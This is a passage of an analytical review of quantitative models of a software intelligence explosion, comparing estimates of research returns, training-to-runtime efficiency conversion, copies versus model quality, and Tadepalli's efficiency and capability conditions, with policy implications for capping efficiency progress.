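|---|---|---|---|---|---|
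| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | about 0.8 |

The workforce doubles at every step, so the time per doubling is multiplied by half the factor by which the number of papers grows. If the number of papers triples, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. If it grows by half, each doubling takes 0.75 times as long. If it doubles, every doubling takes two months and efficiency grows exponentially.

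The eight-month limit in the accelerating case is the sum of a series:

2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Ten doublings, which bring the workforce to 1,024, take about seven and a half months in this case and almost 19 years in the fizzling case.

In the toy model, every new researcher also contributes as much as the first, so λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last, even in the case that accelerates when λ is 1. So a model that counts only copies still needs an assumption about how well many copies work together.

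### How many researchers the chips could run

The toy model starts with one researcher, but a real developer would start with far more. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million for OpenAI, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, by dividing 10^13 tokens a day by 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers, so even 2 million would be an enormous increase.

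A researcher-day here is eight hours of work, while chips run around the clock. If each benchmark run behind the estimate took the full eight hours, 20 million researchers would correspond to about seven million copies running continuously, each producing about 17 tokens a second. To use all these copies for research, OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that an AI as good as an expert costs about as much to run as current systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. If the ratio were 1,000 to one, Chan and colleagues' central figure would fall to 20,000, far below the bottom of their range.

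A smaller starting workforce lowers the constant k, which slows progress but does not change the explosion condition. In the toy model, starting with ten researchers instead of one would bring the limit forward from eight months to about 24 days.

Chan and colleagues note that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would become 100 times larger within months or years, while the US researcher population took seven decades to grow that much. If runtime efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, this growth would take a little over three years.

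### How fast the workforce could grow

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also include hardware growth. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. They estimate that runtime efficiency grows about tenfold a year, based largely on falling prices, and that the physical compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives growth in AI research effort of about 25-fold a year, compared with at most 4% a year for human research effort.

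To reach this figure, they assume that developers turn all progress in training into cheaper running and none of it into better models. They also assume that developers use all the extra compute to run more instances rather than to let each instance think for longer, and that the share of compute going to research stays constant. Finally, they assume that research effort rises in proportion to the number of instances. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this last assumption reasonable but say there is room for disagreement.

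The 25-fold figure includes hardware growth as well as software progress. On fixed hardware, the factor of 2.5 disappears, and so does whatever part of the tenfold gain came from cheaper chips and larger training runs. That part could be large. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold figure by noting that effective compute for training also grows about tenfold a year, but most of that growth comes from physical compute, which rises 4.5-fold, while better training algorithms contribute a factor of about three.

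To convert training gains into runtime gains, they assume that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level. They cite an experiment with AI players of a simple board game, in which a tenfold increase in training compute made up for a roughly 15-fold cut in compute during play. But they note that the Chinchilla scaling law implies a much weaker conversion for language models, where halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. At that rate, a tenfold training gain makes running only about 3.2 times cheaper, and the workforce grows about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

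This hardly matters for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that total research effort will grow much faster once AI contributes as much as humans do, since eightfold growth is still far more than 4%. It matters more for whether progress accelerates on fixed hardware, because the estimates of r are so close to 1.

### Converting training efficiency into runtime efficiency

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) apply the weaker conversion to r itself. Their main model treats a better AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies. They acknowledge that this equivalence is speculative, so they recalculate r in an appendix using only runtime gains.

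Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, the estimate for training efficiency in image recognition that Eth and Davidson also used. To convert it to runtime efficiency, they use the Chinchilla result that making a model Z times smaller improves runtime efficiency by a factor of Z and training efficiency by a factor of Z². A fourfold training gain then comes with only a twofold runtime gain. Other techniques make the computation itself more efficient and help training and running about equally, so a fourfold training gain comes with a runtime gain of about fourfold. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect a fourfold training gain to bring a runtime gain of between twofold and fourfold.

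Every two doublings of training efficiency bring one or two doublings of runtime efficiency. An r of 1.4 for training efficiency therefore becomes an r between 0.7 and 1.4 for runtime efficiency. Davidson and Houlden settle on about 1, which is the threshold.

They then raise the estimate, because developers can also make a model cheaper to run after training it. Besides distillation and quantization, they list pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model, and sending easy tasks to smaller models. Caching also helps by storing earlier results for reuse, especially with AI agents that read the same material many times. With these techniques included, they put r at 1 to 2 and think it is fairly likely to be above 1 even without any capability gains.

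The appendix explains the conversion well, but the size of the increase at the end is a judgement with no calculation behind it. It also leaves out three reductions that Davidson and Houlden make to their main estimate. Two account for fixed hardware, much like the one Eth and Davidson make, and the third accounts for returns that get worse as software approaches its limits. Together, the three reductions lower the estimate from about 4 to 1.2.

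The same proportional cut would reduce the runtime estimate from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. That cut may be too large, since Davidson and Houlden think experiments are much less of a bottleneck for improvements made after the main training run, which include most of the techniques on their list. But even a 50% cut would leave the whole range at or below 1. The appendix's case that runtime returns have been above 1 while hardware was growing is reasonable, but its case that they would stay there once hardware stopped growing is much weaker.

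More direct evidence is scattered. Tadepalli's estimate for language models, 1.36 before pooling, falls within the range of 1 to 2 but comes from only a few models. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's central estimates for older kinds of software, where efficiency means how much computation a program needs to run: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a mathematical method used in planning and scheduling) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson consider these fields less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition.

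### Spending a training gain only once

Davidson and Houlden assume in their conversion that the developer uses the new technique to make a smaller model of the same quality. The developer could instead use it to make a better model, or choose something in between.

Take the invented cluster of 10,000 chips again, where the original model takes one million chip-days to train and each copy needs 10 chips. A new technique halves the size of the model needed for any given capability, which makes training four times cheaper and running two times cheaper. If the Chinchilla law holds, the developer's options include these:

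| Chip-days spent on training | Chip-days the same capability would have taken before | Chips per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1 million | 5 | 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 2 million | about 7 | about 1,400 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 10 | 1,000 |

In the top row, the developer has twice as many researchers as before, all as good as the old ones. In the bottom row, it has the same number as before, but all of them are better. No row has 2,000 copies of the better model, because that model is twice as large as the cheap one, and its size uses up the whole saving in running costs.

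A modeller who doubles the number of copies because of this technique and also credits the developer with the bottom row's capability counts part of the gain twice. Counting only runtime gains avoids this mistake by always choosing the top row. But it ignores the option that developers usually prefer, since people mostly use AI models close to the frontier, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe.

The limit applies only to gains from training. If the developer quantizes the finished model and halves the chips per copy again, the number of copies doubles in every row, provided quality doesn't suffer. Runtime techniques like this add copies without requiring the developer to give up capability.

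Developers can also use a gain in training efficiency to finish training sooner. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer with a two-month training run and a 30-fold efficiency improvement could cut the run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system. In a variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If five doublings of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, it now takes six, because one is used to shorten training. This change makes little difference to their results.

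### Whether more researchers can replace better ones

Counting copies treats two researchers of a given quality as worth twice as much as one. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, even though human brains differ only modestly in size. They also cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

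The game is suggestive, but voting on each move is a poor way to use tens of thousands of people. Researchers can try many ideas separately and keep the ones that work. A large mediocre workforce should therefore do best where results are easy to check, such as whether a code change makes a model run faster. It should do worst where each idea needs a large training run, because extra copies don't come with extra chips for experiments, so it matters more to choose the right ideas to test.

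Chan and colleagues suspect that no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius. If they are right, a model that leaves out capability gains misses the most valuable part of progress, and counting copies alone gives a cautious lower bound.

But the same objection weakens the assumption that more copies mean proportionally more research. In Davidson and Houlden's main model, 30 times as many researchers would make software progress only 2.8 times faster, while the same researchers thinking 30 times faster would make it 5.5 times faster. Both figures account for the fixed supply of experiment compute. They differ because of the losses when many researchers work in parallel.

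AI copies may suffer less from these losses than human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an argument by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent loss in human research arises because the most capable people go into research first, so each expansion brings in weaker recruits. The millionth copy of an AI is as capable as the first, which would put λ closer to 1. But identical copies may be more likely than different people to have the same ideas.

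Estimates of r come from human workforces that grew gradually. Chan and colleagues doubt that the equations still hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, partly because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. If a jump from thousands of researchers to millions lowers λ, r falls too. Runtime gains could then keep doubling the number of copies, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

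## The view that better models can be counted as extra copies

Counting only copies leaves out smarter researchers, which Davidson expects to drive most of the progress once AI does the research. His main estimate with Houlden includes them by converting a better model into the number of extra copies of the old model that would speed up research as much. Eth and Davidson defined a doubling of software in the same way, but they did not settle how many copies a given improvement in quality is worth. Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies.

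In the invented cluster, then, doubling training efficiency gives the developer the equivalent of 4,000 old copies. Doubling runtime efficiency gives it 2,000.

Their equation for software, S, makes research labour proportional to S and holds experiment compute fixed:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

α (alpha) is the weight of labour in research, and experiment compute has the rest of the weight. Davidson and Houlden set α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, so doubling the number of copies makes progress about 23% faster. Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β. They define r as λα/β instead of λ/β, which keeps the threshold at 1 and lets the shortage of experiment compute lower r instead. The condition is the same as Whitfill and Wu's for σ equal to 1.

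### Evidence for the conversion rate

The rate of 2 is a compromise between two estimates. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight.

In a footnote, they calculate each figure as the sum of two parts. Training with twice the effective compute produces a better model, which doubles the research output of each unit of running compute N times. The better methods also let a smaller model reach that level, which cuts the compute needed to run it by a factor of the square root of two, equivalent to half a doubling of output. The total is N + 0.5, so N is about 1.2 in the experiments and 2 in the human studies. An advance that reduced training compute without shrinking the model would contribute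 only the N doublings.

The paper doesn't describe the experiments, but the figure matches the board-game study that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. In that study, one doubling of training compute was worth about 1.2 doublings of compute during play, and adding the half gives 1.7. If this is the source, the experimenters measured how well AI players performed with different amounts of training and of compute during play. This is quite different from counting copies, because the extra compute during play let one player think harder rather than adding players. A simple board game also gives clear and immediate results, which AI research often doesn't.

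Evidence from people needs an extra step, because nobody trains people with a known amount of compute. A modeller has to estimate how far extra compute would move an AI up the range of human ability, and then how much more work people higher in that range get done. Estimates of the first quantity vary widely. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute would move an AI up by around one standard deviation of human ability, partly by comparing the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a rough calculation made for another purpose, Davidson and Houlden equate doubling the computation in a human lifetime of learning with about 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, which would come to more than six standard deviations for a tenfold increase.

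Greenblatt's own conversion rate, in an appendix on algorithmic improvement and labour production, is only about 1.1. He gets this figure by adding a small bonus for speed and productivity to the gains from lower running costs, and he says he has no principled way to estimate the bonus.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the same estimate for image recognition as Eth and Davidson, and adjust it five times:

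| Reason for the change | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, for training efficiency | | 1.4 |
| Better models are worth more than the efficiency gain alone | 1.4 × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 2.8 × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | a judgement | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 3 × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation | 1.7 − 0.5 | 1.2 |

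For the increase from 2.8 to 4, they allow for possible diminishing returns from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding if the underlying model stays the same.

The cut to 3 is fairly small because the most important experiments are close to the size of the largest models, and growing compute hasn't increased the number of these experiments.

The factor of 9/16 comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months and OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, so its figure excludes gains from algorithms that help only at larger scales. The amount of hardware needed to reach a fixed level shrinks over time, and Davidson and Houlden note that progress might be slightly faster on hardware of constant size. The factor may therefore be slightly too low.

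Finally, they assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls evenly to zero over that distance. They allow for about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by roughly 0.5. Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

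The conversion rate also changes their figure for the recent pace of software progress. Like Eth and Davidson, they take six months as the doubling time of training efficiency. Since each of these doublings counts as two doublings of copies, software doubles every three months. A year of the same progress now counts as four doublings instead of two, although AI hasn't improved any faster.

### What r would be without the conversion

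If a doubling of training efficiency counts as only one doubling of copies, the chain starts at 1.4 and goes to 2.0, 1.5, 0.86 and finally 0.6. This is half the published estimate, because each later step changes r by a fixed proportion (the last one removes about 30%). The final r is therefore always about 0.6 times the conversion rate:

| Conversion rate | Basis | Final r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No extra credit for capability | 0.6 |
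| 1.7 | Toy machine-learning experiments | 1.0 |
| 2 | Davidson and Houlden's choice | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Human productivity studies | 1.5 |

The experiments, which Davidson and Houlden trust more, put r almost exactly at the threshold. The estimate is clearly above it only when the human studies are included. Without the conversion, the range for r becomes 0.2 to 1.8, and the chance that r is above 1 falls from 58% to 27%. An r of 0.6 is at the top of the range that the same cuts gave for runtime gains alone.

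### How much progress fits into a year

To turn r into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that deploying it would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They place the limits of software 6 to 16 factors of ten further on, which is worth 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. Then they simulate many cases on fixed hardware, drawing these values, r and λα at random from their ranges. The results are:

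| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

These are years of total AI progress at the recent pace, and Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of it. Three years' worth of total progress is therefore equivalent to six years' worth of software progress. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

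With every value in their equations set to its median, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days, which is three months divided by eight. The doublings then get shorter, but r falls below 1 in less than three months as software approaches its limits. At its fastest, progress is only about a sixth faster than at the start. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which amounts to a little over three years of AI progress, and most of this comes from the initial eightfold jump.

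Without the conversion, the same calculation starts with an r of 0.6 and a doubling time of about 23 days. Progress slows from the beginning, but the first year still includes about two years' worth. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends largely on the conversion rate, but a big speed-up at full automation doesn't. The 18% chance of ten years' progress in one year depends on it much more, because r has to stay high for a long time in those cases.

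They also need distant limits, for which the evidence is weakest. Davidson and Houlden guess how much AI could improve on human learning through better data, better learning algorithms and better coordination, then multiply the guesses. When a critic asked why one of the ranges wasn't far wider, Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than the simulation allowed. He reran it, allowing up to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement over human learning instead of 10. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed.

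### Researchers that no number of copies could match

Another critic doubted that better models can be converted into a number of extra copies at all. The critic argued that a few months after full automation, the best AI researchers might make advances in a month that no number of humans working in parallel could make, in which case no finite number of copies would be equivalent to one of them. Data on growing populations of human researchers couldn't establish the conversion rate either, because those populations never included anyone with such abilities.

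Davidson replied that he only needs to ask how many average researchers would match one who is slightly better than average, not how many would match a genius. Suppose that a researcher one standard deviation better is worth three average ones, and that tripling the workforce makes progress 1.5 times faster. He then assumes that each further standard deviation also makes progress 1.5 times faster. An improvement of six standard deviations would make progress about 11 times faster, even if no number of average researchers could achieve that.

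The equations represent this gain as an enormous number of copies, and each tripling of that number keeps raising the pace by the same factor. Davidson concedes that this would be wildly unrealistic for actual copies, but he thinks it is appropriate if most of them stand for better quality and better quality keeps helping at a constant rate. He hopes the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

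This is a good answer to the charge that the copies couldn't exist, because the copies are only a unit of account. The important quantity is how much a given increase in effective compute speeds up research. At a conversion rate of 2, a tenfold increase is worth 100 times as many copies, which makes progress about four times faster. The critic's other point still stands, because we can't tell from human data whether each step keeps the same value beyond the best humans.

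Davidson checked the factor of four against a survey of AI researchers done for *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. Their answers implied that a lab staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. On Greenblatt's estimates, closing that gap takes a little over two tenfold increases in effective compute, so each tenfold increase multiplies the pace of progress by only about 2.2. This would put the conversion rate at about 1.1 and r at about 0.7.

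But that comparison counts only the gain in quality from the extra compute. Davidson and Houlden report Greenblatt's guess that a million-fold increase in compute would bring 1,000 times as many copies, thinking four times as fast, and a gain in quality 2.7 times the gap between a median and a top expert. In their model, the extra copies make progress about 8 times faster, and the extra speed doubles that rate. If the survey figure holds at every step, the gain in quality makes progress another 140 times faster. Together, these gains speed up progress by a factor of about 3.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the factor of four that Davidson started with.

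Most of this gain comes from abilities that no human researcher has. One step in Greenblatt's analysis for Redwood Research involves ability 11 standard deviations above the median. He thinks that is probably well outside the human range, though perhaps not by a huge qualitative margin.

The critic also had a reason to expect larger returns at that level. A person who had memorised and understood the whole internet would approach research from a direction nobody had tried, and might find many easy ideas that everyone else had missed. Each new AI smarter than all its predecessors could have the same advantage, however hard it had become for them to find ideas. Davidson found this interesting and suggested looking for the effect in people by comparing the tenth-best researcher, rather than the median, with the very best. He guessed that this would raise his estimate of what better researchers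 are worth.

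## The view that cheaper running and wider ability are both necessary

In the model Tadepalli published in October 2026, a developer needs both cheaper running and wider ability, and more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If a better model were instead worth some number of copies of a worse one, enough copies of the worse one could replace it. Tadepalli points out that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and he finds this implausible.

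Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI systems now carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research work AI does per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

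He adapts a model of automation and economic growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, replacing machines with compute. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) makes a similar division for research in any field. In his account, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

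### Why neither is enough alone

Suppose the developer with the hypothetical cluster also employs 1,000 people, and that each AI copy does as much work as one person on any task AI can do. The developer divides people and copies among the tasks to get as much research done as possible.

The result depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli measures this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, as Whitfill and Wu did for labour and compute. He assumes that σ is below 1, so every task is necessary and the neglected ones hold back the rest. At a σ of 0.5, his formula for total research effort, R, becomes fairly simple:

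R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do (Davidson and Houlden used the letter for the weight of labour), X is the number of AI researchers and L is the number of people. The formula holds until α reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, so few tasks need people that the developer does best to put some of them back on tasks AI can do, and R is simply L + X. With 1,000 people, research effort is equivalent to the following numbers of people who can do every task:

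| AI researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,640 | 10,990 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,960 | 55,200 | 101,000 |
| Unlimited | 4,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |

If AI can do only half the tasks, having 100 times as many AI researchers doesn't quite double research effort. The automated half gets done very quickly, but people still have to do the other half. Economists call it a Baumol effect when some tasks become far more productive and overall progress comes to depend on the tasks that don't.

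If there are only 1,000 automated researchers, raising AI's share of tasks from 50% to 99% adds nothing. The same copies must cover almost twice as many tasks, so each task gets about half as much AI work. Wider ability is valuable when there are plenty of copies, but it doesn't increase their number. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers.

### The condition for an explosion

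Research effort therefore has two ceilings, whatever the value of σ below 1:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first is the total supply of labour. The second is a ceiling, the amount of research the developer could do with unlimited AI labour. When σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If people have to do a quarter of the tasks, 1,000 people can keep up with the work of 4,000, because they can ignore the other three quarters. A higher σ raises the ceiling, because abundant AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. At a σ of 0.5, the same 1,000 people can keep up with the work of 16,000.

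Tadepalli then links both ceilings to the level of software, A. Every 1% rise in A makes AI η% (eta) more efficient and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ% (mu). With Z for the fixed stock of inference compute and c for a constant:

X = c × Z × A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

The law of motion is the usual one, with the growth rate of A proportional to R^λ / A^β. Once AI labour far exceeds human labour, the first ceiling rises in proportion to A^η and the second in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Putting each into the law of motion gives two limits on the pace of progress:

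growth rate of A ≤ constant × A^(λη − β)

growth rate of A ≤ constant × A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

Progress can keep accelerating only if both exponents are positive. Dividing by β turns these requirements into two returns to research:

r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The smaller of η and μ/(1−σ) has to exceed 1, and Tadepalli also proves that this is enough. As A grows very large, research effort becomes proportional to A raised to the smaller of the two, so that exponent eventually determines the growth rate.

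The efficiency condition is the same as r > 1 in a model that counts only copies. The capability condition is new and lets Tadepalli drop the assumption of full automation. In his model, people always do some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if their share shrinks fast enough.

### What counts as efficiency

These definitions differ from ordinary usage, and from the division between training and runtime efficiency:

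| Change | Usual name | Tadepalli's name |
|---|---|---|
| A model does the same work on half the chips | Runtime efficiency | Efficiency |
| A model writes better code at the same running cost | Capability | Efficiency |
| AI becomes better than any person at a task it could already do | Capability | Efficiency |
| AI can do a research task that only people could do before | Capability | Capability |
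| Training an equally good model takes half the compute | Training efficiency | Neither, until the developer uses the saving |

A gain in training efficiency therefore raises capability only if the new model can do tasks that AI couldn't do before. A developer can also use the gain to make a smaller model or one that does familiar tasks better, but Tadepalli counts both as efficiency.

He treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so doing the task superbly is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. He concedes that this brings back the problem of the students and Radford, since it implies that enough poor attempts at choosing a research direction would add up to a good one. He finds the assumption more palatable for one task than for research as a whole, which seems right for debugging but doubtful for choosing directions.

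Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency may be too low by his own definition. He bases it on the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which leaves out any improvement in quality beyond that level. If counting those improvements raised the estimate by half, r_E would rise from 1.07 to about 1.6.

### Estimating the two returns

The level of software has no natural unit, so nobody can observe η, μ or β separately. But when growth is steady, r_E, like r in the simple model, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

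r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous annual rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, pooling estimates from running and training costs. He estimates that research effort grows at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, based on staff numbers at AI companies since late 2022. Those numbers include an estimate for OpenAI from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

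Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. To calculate how much a longer horizon increases the share of tasks AI can do, he also needs to know how research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths.

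He fitted a Pareto distribution to the times people took on METR's tasks, weighting each task by its length. Under this distribution, every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human-only work. That fraction depends on an exponent, k, which he estimates at 1.31, so each doubling leaves 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of the human-only work.

Time horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which wouldn't continue on fixed hardware. For σ, he borrows the value of 0.61 from GATE, because nobody has estimated it for research tasks. Apart from rounding, the result is:

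r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45

Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. It also cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit set by human work 11-fold. Both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition holds only narrowly.

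### How uncertain the results are

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates, 200,000 times:

| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The efficiency return (r_E) exceeds 1 in 56% of draws, the capability return (r_C) in 85%, and both in 49%, so requiring both makes an explosion look less likely than requiring either one alone. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C.

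The central estimate of 3.45 for capability also looks high compared with his simulation's median of 2.01. His ranges for σ and k extend much further below his central values than above them. This narrows the gap between the returns to capability and efficiency, but efficiency still has the lower return in 80% of draws.

Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether a draw produces an explosion. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in this outcome, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

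### An update with faster time horizons

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If everything else stays the same, the capability return rises in proportion:

r_C = 3.45 × 131/110 = about 4.1

The efficiency return is still 1.07, so it still determines the outcome. Even a large slowdown in the growth of time horizons wouldn't change this. With the other inputs at their central values, r_C falls to 1.07 only when the horizon takes about 14 months to double, and to 1 at about 15 months.

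But it may be wrong to combine the newer figure with the older estimate of research effort. Tadepalli could measure research effort by staff numbers because AI contributed only a small share of research during the period he studied. That is harder to assume now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

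If AI is adding substantially to research effort, that effort is growing faster than staff numbers. If it grows at a rate of 1.15 instead of 0.86, r_C is about 3.1 with the new time horizons, but r_E falls to 0.8 unless efficiency progress has also sped up. A fair update should measure all three growth rates over the same months.

### Which ceiling limits research now

Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run. At the start, the main limit may be the range of tasks AI can do rather than the cost of running it, because developers might already be able to run millions of copies, as Chan and colleagues estimated.

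Suppose the developer with 1,000 employees has 10 million AI researchers, and σ is still 0.5. If AI can do half the tasks, research effort is equivalent to about 4,000 people, and doubling the number of copies adds less than one person's worth. Raising AI's share of the tasks from 50% to 75% increases research effort to about 16,000. Cheaper running begins to matter a great deal only when people do about 1% of the tasks, because doubling the copies then increases research effort by about a third.

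Progress could therefore accelerate for some time even if r_E is below 1. While human work is the bottleneck, the capability return determines the pace. Once AI can do nearly everything, copies become scarce and progress slows. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion rightly excludes such temporary acceleration, but it could still bring very large advances. It could happen in many of the 37% of draws where only the capability condition holds. He notes that another recent model, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, treats AI labour as abundant and leaves efficiency out. That may be a reasonable simplification early on but a poor one near the end.

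If human work is the limit today and r_C is 3.45, software progress should already be able to accelerate without more hardware or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for this to happen, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. But their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%. Both calculations rest on weak data, but the disagreement is a reason to doubt that capability returns have so far been as high as Tadepalli's central figure.

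Cunningham and colleagues also allow the strength of these feedback loops to change over time. Tadepalli instead holds η and μ constant however advanced the software becomes. This lets him estimate a long-run condition from historical growth rates, but a constant μ means AI takes over the last few human tasks as steadily as the first. If the last tasks are the hardest, μ falls and r_C could eventually drop below 1, even if estimates from historical data had made that seem unlikely.

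### Capping efficiency progress

Tadepalli concludes that a regulator who wants to prevent or slow an explosion should consider limiting efficiency progress before capability progress. In his model, the lower of the two returns governs how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. Because r_E is the lower one, any cut to it weakens that acceleration, while a cut to r_C has no effect until it brings r_C below r_E.

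At his central estimates, lowering r_E by about 6% would be enough to rule out an explosion, while doing so through capability would require lowering r_C by about 71%. The cut to r_E is small only because its central estimate, 1.07, is close to the threshold of 1. At the top of the 95% interval for r_E, the regulator would have to remove about 60% of efficiency progress.

A regulator would also find this cap difficult to define. The cap would have to ensure that each doubling of cumulative research effort, including the work of AI, at most doubles efficiency, so the regulator would need good measurements of the most uncertain number in the calculation. And because Tadepalli counts better work on an automated task as efficiency, a limit on running costs alone would leave part of r_E uncapped.

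The cap would also have little effect early on, because making copies more expensive hardly reduces research effort while human work limits research, as in the example with 10 million AI researchers. A cap could stop progress from accelerating indefinitely, but a regulator worried about the first year after a sudden advance might do better to limit which research tasks developers automate.

### Whether time horizons measure capability

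The capability estimate depends on very few long tasks. Tadepalli fitted the Pareto distribution to the 15 of 96 tasks in his sample that were longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours. In the January 2026 release of the task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Public models have since reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the fit now has to cover tasks longer than any in the sample.

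When Tadepalli fitted the same distribution to tasks of more than one hour, k fell from 1.31 to 0.52. Either this change or setting σ to 0, so that research needs every task in fixed proportions, would reduce r_C to about 1.4 and leave efficiency as the tighter limit. Both together would reduce r_C to about 0.5, and capability would then prevent an explosion.

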